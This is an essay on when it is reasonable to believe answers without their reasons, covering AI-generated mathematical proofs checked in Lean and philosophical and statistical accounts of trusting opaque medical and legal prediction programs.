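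Bastounis and colleagues describe two places where OpenAI's paper and code differ. The first is a lemma bounding the size of the solution to an auxiliary equation. To control *m* derivatives of the solution, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the function on the other side of the equation, and the code uses *m* + 5. Both arguments break the function into infinitely many waves and add up their sizes, so the sizes must shrink fast enough to give a finite total. They shrink with the cube of the frequency in the paper and with its fourth power in the code, and the faster rate requires the extra derivative. The function has derivatives of every order, so the difference may well be harmless to the theorem, but the code does not confirm the lemma as OpenAI printed it.

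The second difference is in an argument that two solutions must be identical. The paper bounds a pressure term using one measure of the difference between the two velocities. The bound in the code also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place, and the code reaches it by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues also put their concerns about both passages to GPT-6 Astra, which agreed each time after about three minutes. Its agreement adds little evidence, since they had told it what they suspected. The stronger evidence is in the paper and the code, which they checked by hand and other mathematicians can compare.

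They conclude that OpenAI's paper needs the same peer review as any other, regardless of what Lean has accepted, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does represent a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but mathematicians working through the paper are studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

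Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could faithfully translate every mathematical text into code. Resolving the ambiguities of ordinary prose can be harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. This result is about all possible texts, so specialists can still compare one paper with its code, although those who have done so found the work delicate and slow.

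On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this a stronger result. When Hindustan Times reported on the paper, Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

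### A proof that OpenAI has not released

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had made progress on another Millennium problem. It concerns Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics. Physicists already use the theory because its predictions match their measurements. Mathematicians want a proof that it exists, meaning that it has a consistent definition, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning roughly that its lightest particle has mass above zero. OpenAI has claimed a proof of existence but has said little else.

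The proof is 1,147 pages long. In early November, OpenAI was still withholding it while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Until it is released, other mathematicians cannot run a checker on it, so they can only defer to OpenAI or suspend judgement.

OpenAI was more open with another large batch of results in October, when it published about 720 manuscripts by an unreleased model (The Next Web counted 722 and Mehta counted 719). Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results it had not formalised could contain errors. Mathematicians can at least check the code and read the statement of a formalised result.

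### The Riemann Hypothesis

On the day of the second Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge also announced that he and Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The problem dates from 1859, and Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to prove it every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no conventional paper. In the note, he wrote that he had found the general approach and a simpler setting in which it worked, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, and warned that his summary of Claude's parts might make no sense. The note's timeline starts on 6 October, and he made the discovery late on 15 November, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved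 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, for eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities gave their verdict the next day. In a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprinted in full, they expressed "full confidence" in the proof and described four checks:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
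- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, including Lean's official kernel and others in different programming languages, had accepted the exported proof.

They took these precautions because people can fool a careless check. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Violeta Hernández recalled a proposed blockchain of verified proofs that other users immediately found ways to cheat. Lean files can also contain malicious code, so the communities ran their checkers on an exported version that could not run any code. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

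Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran his own checks on all 175,187 files of the library. He found that its five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The theorems cover the original Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version for a wider family of functions.

People who believe the theorem because its proof was checked don't have to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. They still have to trust the checkers, the computers that ran them and the people who read the theorem's statement. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions that the announcement came in the week of Anthropic's stock market debut. A reader could reasonably have discounted a press release for that reason, but an author's motives don't affect whether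 a step in the proof is valid.

Much of the code was unnecessary. Alpöge described it as "full of garbage", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. His note had also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which newspapers reported, but he later admitted that this was a joke. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions on 25 November, one of about 300,000 lines and one of about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shorter one the next day and found no errors. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in about 26 working days. Lean code is a poor substitute for an explanation, though, and mathematicians have begun writing the argument out for people.

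Nobody had documented a serious error by 1 December, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a further wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the institute had drawn up the rules before AI and had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize.

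### What mathematicians think they have gained

James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields Medalist, told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99 percent certain the Riemann proof was correct. He was delighted to see the question settled but a little disappointed that an AI had produced the proof, and he pointed out that nobody yet fully understood it.

Other mathematicians put more weight on the missing explanation. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes proofs as conferring the highest degree of certainty "as well as imparting understanding". Alpöge's code provided that certainty but not the understanding. Several mathematicians had complained at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, before his announcement, that AI companies were publishing almost impenetrable papers and risked creating an illusion of progress. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial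 College London, an expert on Lean, said the companies were doing only one part of the job.

A proof can be useful before anyone can explain it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, and a valid proof of the hypothesis would make those theorems unconditional. Anyone looking for a counterexample could stop. Mathematicians would know that the hypothesis is true, but most of them could not yet use the proof's reasoning to prove anything else.

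On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to another family of zeta functions. The new code passes an independent check, but it adds three axioms meant to stand for published theorems. Root.cz reports that somebody still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems exactly. If they do, Axiom Math applied the argument to new cases, which is one test of understanding, while many number theorists were still trying to follow the original.

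Mathematicians have previously verified proofs they did not fully understand. In 2020 Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, asked Lean users to check one of his own theorems because he was not entirely sure of it. A team led by Johan Commelin found only minor corrections, and verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). But Scholze had devised the argument and could explain its ideas. When the Lean communities certified the Riemann proof, even its author could not explain all the ideas in it.

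Bridson has called the announcement historic and expects understanding the proof to take time. Alpöge thinks short arguments will follow fairly quickly, and says he intends to learn the proof and write it up properly. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the new ideas.

### Why most fields have no such checker

Engineers also use formal verification outside mathematics to check the designs of computer chips, and researchers in France have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits, as Mehta reports. In these cases someone can write down exactly what the design or program should do, and whether it does so is a question of logic. But a proof about a chip's design does not rule out a flaw in the silicon, and a correct benefits program can still calculate the wrong amount if a family misstates its income.

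A proof checker can verify much less about a diagnosis than about a theorem. Nobody can write axioms that would let a checker deduce from a photograph that a mole is malignant, since two moles can look the same when only one is cancerous. Engineers could prove that a diagnostic program follows its specification exactly, but its diagnosis might still be false because the specification was wrong about cancer.

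Proving something about a physical theory's equations does not show that the theory describes the world correctly. A proof that the Navier–Stokes equations allow infinite speed is about the equations, and real water can behave differently. Physicists trust Yang–Mills theory because of measurements, which a proof checker such as Lean cannot make. In most fields, people worry more about whether the premises are true than about whether the conclusion follows from them, and they have to test the premises by observation. To find out whether a program's warnings of heart attacks are accurate, a doctor has to follow the patients and count the heart attacks.

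## When it is reasonable to believe an answer without its reasons

Few doctors could spend ten years counting heart attacks before deciding whether to believe a program's warning. They would read a study by someone who had, and most would take its figures on trust. People take most of what they believe on trust in the same way. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) wrote that he believed smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because its carburettor needed rebuilding, though he had no evidence for either.

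### Relying on other people's reasons

Hardwig argued that it can be rational to believe a claim without having the evidence for it. In one example, a cancer researcher tells him that laetrile, a supposed remedy, does not cure cancer. Hardwig has none of her evidence, but he has good reasons to think that she has done the work needed to find out. He concludes that this gives him good reasons to believe the claim, even if he could never understand her studies. If such beliefs were irrational, most beliefs in a complex society would be too, because nobody can check more than a few of them. People would also become less rational as their society learned more, which Hardwig thought paradoxical.

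Hardwig admitted that the layperson's reason is odd, because it is evidence about the researcher rather than about laetrile. In his view, the case against laetrile gets no stronger when a layperson hears of it. Anyone who uses Bayes' rule will disagree, since a competent researcher is more likely to report that laetrile fails if it does. He thought this dispute mattered little, because the layperson's reasons would depend on the expert's either way.

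Hardwig held that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. This is harder to satisfy when the expert is a machine. A doctor who uses a program to diagnose moles may rely on its manufacturer, who relies on engineers, but the engineers do not know why the program called a particular mole malignant. They may know how often its diagnoses agreed with biopsies. The chain then ends in evidence about the program, which supports the diagnosis only as far as it covers similar moles.

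Hardwig also thought it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on his illness and diagnoses himself will usually do worse than a doctor. He can raise objections, but only someone with the doctor's training can judge whether they are good. If he cannot judge the reasons, he will also struggle to tell who the experts are. He can ask other doctors, but then he relies on them too. If the best experts disagree, Hardwig advises suspending belief or admitting that any choice between them has no rational basis.

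Laypeople can reasonably refuse to believe an expert if they have grounds to think the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is protecting colleagues. Such suspicions matter less to fellow experts, who can test the expert's argument. Nobody can test the argument behind an opaque program's answer, so specialists have the same reason as laypeople to ask who profits from it.

Much of science depends on the same kind of trust. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment and collecting the data each took about 50 person-years, and many of the authors did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig argued that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence or perhaps even fully understanding the claim, or only the whole group knows it. The comparison with an AI's result is imperfect,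 because each part of the physicists' work had someone who could defend it, while nobody can defend the individual steps of a neural network's calculation.

### Whether people need grounds for trusting a speaker

Hardwig's layperson has reasons to trust the expert. But people also believe strangers, such as a passer-by who tells them the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this the vulnerability problem, since the hearer seems to have only the speaker's word to rely on. Plato and Locke both considered testimony an inferior source of belief for this reason.

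Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that people may accept any statement they understand that is presented to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons to doubt it. He called this right an entitlement. *Testimonial Entitlement and the Function of Comprehension* uses the word for support that does not depend on reasons the believer could give, and gives perception as the standard example. Someone who sees a cup on the table may believe it is there without first proving that her eyes work.

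Elizabeth Fricker argued in 1994 that hearers need positive grounds for trusting a speaker. On this view, someone asking for directions should have some reason to think that the person answering is sincere and knows the town. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists several objections to such requirements. One is that hearers have checked too few statements to generalise from them. Another is that young children learn a great deal from what adults tell them but could not meet the requirement.

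Burge argues that a message the hearer can understand normally comes from a rational source, and that a rational source can normally be expected to present truths, so the hearer may accept the message unless something counts against it. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) describes this argument as letting hearers rely by default on both their own understanding and the rationality of the source. The second default is easier to attack, because a rational person may have good reasons to lie. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy and Appeals to Expert Testimony* (2006) objects that Burge's view cannot adequately separate a legitimate appeal to an expert from a fallacious appeal to someone with no expertise, because if both make clear statements, the hearer has the same default right to believe either of them.

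### Speaker, instrument or neither

If a language model counts as a speaker, Burge's principle seems to give users a default right to believe what the model writes. But the principle relies on a link between clear statements and rational sources, and that link is weaker for language models because a machine trained to produce fluent text can describe a nonexistent disease as clearly as a real one.

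Another part of Burge's view makes the default harder to extend to AI. According to *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998), Burge thinks the psychological processes behind conversation preserve the justification for a belief but add none. If the model had no justification for its statement, a user would get none by reading it.

In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman asks how a speaker's claim to know something could entitle a hearer to believe it when the hearer may have no idea what the speaker's grounds are. If telling is a way of inviting trust, it matters who will take responsibility if the statement is false. A doctor or a company can do that, but it is doubtful that a program can.

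Treating the AI as an instrument avoids these questions. Nobody thinks a thermometer is sincere, and people who rely on one assume that somebody has checked it against known temperatures. They therefore have no right to believe a reading merely because they understand it. They need grounds for thinking the thermometer is calibrated, much as Fricker requires grounds for thinking a speaker is honest and competent.

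A neural network is an unusual instrument, however. Physicists can explain why the liquid in a thermometer rises and use that explanation to predict when the thermometer will give a false reading. Engineers can test a skin classifier on moles with known diagnoses, but they have no comparable theory of how it works. Duede (2022) points out that the opacity of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, also matters in science because scientists value explanation and understanding. Perhaps, then, an AI is neither a speaker nor an ordinary instrument, and its users would have to test it on each task before they could reasonably believe its answers.

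Accepting a claim by default is easier to defend when it is a person's claim about the AI. A manufacturer's report that its program was right in 90 percent of tests is ordinary human testimony. On Burge's view, a doctor may accept it unless she has reason to doubt it, and the manufacturer's interest in sales might be such a reason.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek propose a general account of when people may believe a computer's results. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine, which makes it more likely that the next cup will be good too.

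In *Grounds for trust*, they apply this to simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. A researcher's belief about the results of a simulation is justified if it came from a reliable simulation, even if she could not follow the calculation. On Goldman's version, she would not need to know that the process was reliable. Durán and Formanek add that anyone who calls a method of checking reliable must be able to give reasons for saying so. They describe four sources of such reasons:

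- Verification and validation. Verification establishes that a program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see which results they have in common.
- A history of successes and failures with the methods used to build the simulation.
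- Expert knowledge. Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within a believable range.

Their example of robustness analysis is a comparison by Marco Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people and their contacts, while the other simulated whole populations connected by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second had 5 to 10 percent more of the population affected because it left out the detailed structure of people's contacts. Researchers therefore had reason to believe the timing but to be more careful about the size.

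Durán and Formanek regard verification and validation as stronger support than expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. They accept, however, that scarce data make experts more important than validation in climate science. They offer no way to measure how much reliability each source provides.

A skin classifier doesn't solve equations about cancer, so most of the support for its answers has to come from validation against biopsies. Agreement among several classifiers adds little if they were trained on the same photographs, since they could all have learned to respond to ink in the images. Robustness analysis therefore requires models that differ in relevant ways, such as in their training data.

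One objection is that the checks may be unreliable. Durán and Formanek mention a simulation that starts from random positions. If the program that generates those positions does not make them random, nobody should trust the results. They therefore require a chain of reliable processes, but admit that they cannot say where it ends. A doctor can still trust biopsies, but her trust rests on checks she has not examined.

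Another objection, which philosophers call the generality problem, is that a process can be reliable under one description and unreliable under another. A classifier may be right about 95 percent of all moles but only 60 percent of moles on the soles of the feet. A doctor examining a mole on a patient's sole should use the 60 percent figure, but she may know only the overall one.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

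The philosopher Alex London thinks that doctors already defer in this way, and that they are right to. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, says that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to make diagnoses and predictions, and undervalue statistical methods. In 2019 he argued against requiring medical AI to be explainable. His argument has three main premises:

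1. Doctors can reasonably use a treatment without knowing how it works, provided that careful tests show that it does.
2. An opaque program that has passed careful tests is in the same position.
3. Choosing a less accurate program because people can follow it harms patients.

London supports the first with familiar drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from a cancerous breast, on the theory that this made the disease less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A died more often than those who did not.

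These examples show that a tested treatment is better than an untested theory, but they don't show that tested theories are worthless. London agrees that structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand, and that this knowledge helps them build and improve other bridges. He thinks medicine rarely has such complete causal knowledge.

The comparison between drugs and programs is more doubtful. A drug trial can compare what happens to patients with and without the drug, whereas engineers may have tested a classifier only on stored photographs. To address this, London wants developers to test programs on varied sets of data and then compare them with usual care in trials that follow real patients. He also wants regulators to approve each program for specific uses, as they do with drugs, and somebody to keep checking its accuracy afterwards. His argument therefore supports deference only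 to programs that have passed these tests.

London also points out that doctors' own judgements can be opaque. An experienced doctor may weigh a patient's age, other illnesses and medicines without being able to say exactly how, and an equally qualified colleague might reach a different conclusion. The reasons she gives may be rationalisations. Still, a patient can question her about her judgement, and her colleagues can hold her responsible if it turns out to be careless.

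The remaining premise, about harm, depends on the opaque program being more accurate. If an explainable program misses more cancers than an opaque one, choosing the explainable one will lead to some patients' deaths.

### The case for models that people can follow

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) disputes that models usually have to be opaque to be accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she recommends interpretable models, which are simple or constrained enough for people to follow how they reach a result. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on the same data. Her team could interpret the results and so correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

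Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but an algorithm called CORELS produced a three-rule model that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

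CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The number λ sets how much an extra rule must reduce errors for the algorithm to add it. If λ is 0.01, the rule must reduce errors by at least one percentage point. The search for rules is difficult for a computer, but a defendant can read the result in a few seconds.

Simplicity also makes mistakes less likely and easier to find. If clerks mistype 1 percent of answers independently, about 73 percent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error. A judge who uses COMPAS may not realise that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime. The three rules ignore it too, but anyone who reads them can see that.

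Rudin thinks it is a mistake to keep an opaque model and add an explanation afterwards. People could use the explanation instead of the model if the two matched perfectly, but if they match only nine times in ten, people do not know which explanations are wrong. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, so ProPublica's model could have matched COMPAS's predictions without showing how COMPAS made them.

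*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* answers criticism of this kind. It argues that an approximate explanation can give doctors a better working understanding of a program, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. An explanation could do the first two without being faithful in every case. It is less clear how it could help justify a decision if it gave the wrong reason for it.

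Rudin's evidence is strongest for problems like predicting arrests, where the data are meaningful items such as age. She accepts that deep learning has brought large gains with images, where interpretability is harder to define, though she thinks some forms of it are possible without losing accuracy. She had not found any high-stakes problem that needed a completely opaque model, but she was writing in 2018 about the areas where she had worked. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that a single error may be too many when the stakes are high. That is a reason to choose the program that makes fewer errors, which may or may not be the interpretable one.

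### When conditions change

A good track record can become useless when conditions change, and people who cannot see how a program works may not notice. Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. The network could do well in tests at one hospital and badly at another with different equipment. During the California wildfires of 2018, a proprietary model used by Google rated the air as good while people found ash on their cars. Outsiders cannot find out what went wrong because the model is secret.

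Interpretable models can also fail in new conditions. But if a doctor can see that a model's rule relies on the type of X-ray machine, she can predict that it will fail when the hospital buys new ones. If the program is opaque, London's repeated checks would eventually reveal the problem, but possibly only after enough patients had been misdiagnosed for someone to notice.

### What people are owed

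If a judge has excellent evidence that an opaque program predicts arrests accurately, it may be reasonable for her to believe its score, but a prisoner who is denied parole can still ask for a reason. The arguments for deference are about what she may believe, so they do not settle what she owes him. If somebody typed his age incorrectly, telling him that the program is usually right will not help him find the mistake.

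The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Rudin warns that it is unclear whether an explanation given under these rules has to be accurate, complete or faithful.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. London could accept either rule without giving up his argument, since neither requires a hospital to use a less accurate model. He and Rudin would still disagree about cases where the opaque model is slightly more accurate but the people affected cannot contest its results.

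### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Sullivan's account focuses on the evidence that connects a model with the world, rather than on the inside of the model. Sullivan illustrates this with Thomas Schelling's simple model of segregation, which Schelling first ran with coins on a checkerboard. Two kinds of coin stand for two groups of people, and a coin moves if fewer than 30 percent of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated.

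People can learn from this model without knowing the order in which the coins moved. It shows that mild individual preferences could produce segregation without racist institutions, but not that real cities became segregated this way. To test that, researchers needed evidence about where people choose to live. They gathered it years later, and it gave the idea limited support.

Sullivan says much the same about Deep Patient, a network that predicts disease from medical records. Its makers tested it on 76,214 patients and showed that a single model could predict a wide range of diseases. But a doctor cannot use it to explain why a particular patient developed schizophrenia, because it may have relied on signs that merely accompany the disease. Some philosophers reply that opacity is still an obstacle if understanding a phenomenon means being able to explain it, because explaining it would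 also require knowing how the model works.

Sullivan's argument is about understanding, and belief can require less. A doctor may reasonably believe Deep Patient's prediction because similar predictions have come true, even if nobody knows what connects the records with the disease. The connection becomes important to belief when the program is used at another hospital, because it may be less accurate there if it relied on the tests that doctors at the first hospital tended to order.

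### When a reliable model contradicts the experts

Rich Caruana and colleagues reported a case that tests all these views. A neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. Because doctors consider asthma a serious danger in someone with pneumonia, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk of dying. The network had learned from records of how patients fared after that treatment.

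Suppose a hospital manager knows only that the network has an excellent record and that the doctors disagree with it. Hardwig would tell her to defer to the doctors, unless the network also counts as an expert. In that case the experts are divided, and she should suspend belief if she cannot rank them. Burge's default does not help, because each side's statement is a reason to doubt the other's. Fricker would have her look for grounds to trust each side, and the manager would find some for both.

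Computational reliabilism does better because it requires her to ask which belief the record supports. The network reliably predicted who would die *under the usual treatment*. That would justify believing that asthmatic patients who receive intensive care are less likely to die, but not that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous. A manager who sent these patients home because she believed the latter might kill some of them. London draws the same distinction. He thinks the network could help identify patients who need more than the usual care, provided that nobody uses it to decide who can do without the usual care. In Sullivan's terms, evidence connected the scores to what happened to treated patients, but not to how ill they were when they arrived.

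The case also supports Rudin, since a doctor who saw the rule "asthma lowers risk" would know at once that something was wrong. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate but more transparent model that let them adjust the weight given to asthma. London would ask how many other patients might receive worse predictions as a result.

Here the doctors and the network were answering different questions. When they answer the same question, the doctors' consensus may be wrong, as it was when it favored removing as much of the breast as possible. Comparing their accuracy on the same patients is then useful. If each answers yes or no and the program is right more often overall, it must also have been right more often when they disagreed, because both did equally well on the cases where they agreed.

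Suppose a program and a hospital's doctors disagree about 40 patients in 1,000, and the program is right about 30 of them. A doctor who knows nothing else about a new disagreement has good reason to side with the program. But if all 10 of its mistakes involved people with the same rare condition, and her patient has that condition, she should side with her colleagues. If the hospital recorded the details and outcome of each disagreement, she could check which kind of case she had.

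## How far an unexplained answer should move a belief

Few hospitals keep a record of disagreements like that, and a doctor often has only one verdict without reasons. She can still use Bayes' rule to work out how far to change her mind. Suppose a condition affects 1 patient in 100, and a program is right 90 percent of the time whether or not the patient has it. A positive verdict again has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it turns prior odds of 1 to 99 into posterior odds of 9 to 99, a probability of 8.3 percent.

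### What an explanation adds

If the program also gives a reason, the doctor should ask how often correct positive verdicts come with a reason like that, and how often wrong ones do. Suppose the program can point to an abnormality specialists recognise for 60 percent of its correct positive verdicts and 20 percent of its wrong ones. Such a reason is three times as likely to accompany a correct verdict as a wrong one, so it raises the odds that the verdict is correct to 27 to 99, a probability of about 21 percent.

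If a good explanation would make the doctor more confident in a positive verdict, the lack of one should make her less confident. The program cannot point to an abnormality in 40 percent of its correct positive verdicts and 80 percent of its wrong ones. When this happens, the odds that the patient has the condition halve, leaving a 4.3 percent chance.

Some programs write a fluent paragraph to go with every verdict. If the program would have written an equally persuasive paragraph for a wrong verdict, the paragraph has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 8.3 percent. As a rough test, the doctor could ask the program to defend the opposite verdict on the same patient, and see whether a colleague can tell which defence came first.

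Even a valid argument can mislead. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, imagine three unknown numbers, each either +1 or −1. Someone who knows nothing more about them should guess that they add up to 0. A proof that the first number is +1 raises the guess to 1, but if the other two are both −1, the total is −1 and the proof has moved the guess the wrong way. This can happen by bad luck, or because someone who wants to mislead proves only the facts that point in one direction.

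Hearing from the other side doesn't always help. For example, two debaters might take turns revealing one number each from a set of 300, of which 100 are +2 and 200 are −1. The total is 0, but if one debater tries to make it look large and the other tries to make it look small, the revealed numbers add up to +100 after 100 turns each. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar debate over an infinite series, in which the estimate grows without limit although the true sum is finite. They conclude that a listener also needs to consider how the speaker chose the arguments, which a doctor reading an AI's explanation rarely knows.

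### When nobody knows how reliable the source is

So far the doctor has known that the program is right 90 percent of the time. If she doesn't know how good it is, a surprising verdict is evidence about the program as well as the patient. In 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a model of how to revise both beliefs together. In it, a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one answers at random. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares this model with later ones.

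No real program is always right, so suppose instead that the doctor thinks the program is equally likely to be 95 percent accurate or no better than a coin flip. It returns a positive result for a condition that 1 patient in 100 has. The table shows what would happen with 20,000 patients, half assessed by a 95 percent accurate program and half by a coin flip.

| | Positive verdicts, patient has the condition | Positive verdicts, patient does not | All positive verdicts |
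|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate program | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Coin flip | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| Both | 145 | 5,445 | 5,590 |

Of the 5,590 positive verdicts, 145 are correct, so the chance that the patient has the condition rises from 1 percent to only 2.6 percent. Only 590 came from the accurate program, so the chance that the doctor is using an accurate program falls from 50 percent to 10.6 percent. A coin flip returns "positive" for half of all healthy patients and an accurate program for only one in twenty, so an unlikely verdict suggests that the program is flipping a coin. If the accurate program were perfect, as Bovens and Hartmann assume, the chance that the patient has the condition would be 2.9 percent, and the chance that the doctor is using the accurate program would be 2.0 percent.

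In experiments by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, people's judgements gave the model some support. But the model is hard to apply correctly over a series of verdicts, because beliefs about the patient and the program become linked. After the first positive verdict, the patient has a 2.6 percent chance of having the condition, and the program has a 10.6 percent chance of being accurate. The program's chance of being accurate is 66 percent if she has the condition, but only 9 percent if she does not. Suppose the program assesses her again, with a fresh chance of error, and returns another positive verdict. A doctor who remembers only the 2.6 and 10.6 percent figures, and treats them as unrelated, will calculate a 3.1 percent chance that she has the condition, when the correct figure is 4.4 percent.

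Merdes and colleagues point out that this shortcut also makes a person's final belief depend on the order in which the reports arrived. To avoid this, the doctor would have to remember every report and redo the whole calculation each time a new one came in.

### A good source and a wrong prior

It is reasonable to trust a source less for making unlikely claims if the claims really are unlikely. But suppose the program is 95 percent accurate and half the patients in this clinic have the condition, while the doctor still believes that only 1 in 100 does. If she had started from the correct figure, the first positive verdict would have raised her estimate of the patient's chance of having the condition from 50 to 72.5 percent and left her trust in the program unchanged. Because she started from 1 percent, she puts the chance at only 2.6 percent and thinks the program is probably worthless.

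Her trust will keep falling. By her reckoning, each positive verdict on a new patient multiplies the odds that the program is accurate by 0.118, and each negative verdict by 1.88. If the program returns five positive and five negative verdicts on its first ten patients, as an accurate program might well do in this clinic, she will put the chance that it is accurate at about 0.05 percent. Her arithmetic is correct. Admitting that the condition might be common would not have been enough to restore her trust, because a coin flip would also return about five positives in ten, and she could not distinguish it from an accurate program by the verdicts alone.

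Merdes and colleagues used simulations to test how well people would do if they judged a source by how closely its reports matched their expectations. Each simulated person received ten reports about a claim from one source. Two groups revised their beliefs about both the claim and the source's reliability after every report. One of these groups used Bovens and Hartmann's model, and the other used a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a source's accuracy can lie anywhere from always wrong to always right. A comparison group revised only their belief about the claim and treated the source as 66 percent reliable throughout.

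When the simulated people began with no idea whether the claim was true, those who revised their trust in the source were hardly more accurate than those who did not. None of them did well when the source was systematically wrong. They began by mildly trusting it, and because they could not check any of its answers, they could not tell ten consistently false answers from ten consistently true ones.

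Telling the simulated people how often such claims were true helped in some cases. But when the claims were almost always true or almost always false, those who revised their trust relied so heavily on their expectations that they nearly ignored the reports. In those cases, when the source was highly reliable, the people using Olsson's model did worse than those who never revised their trust. These results come from two models and short runs of reports, but they suggest that a doctor shouldn't expect to learn how good a program is from how often she agrees with it.

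### How a track record helps

The doctor can avoid the problem by testing the program on questions whose answers she can find out. She would then be judging the evidence by outcomes, which Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) distinguish from judging it by expectations in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*

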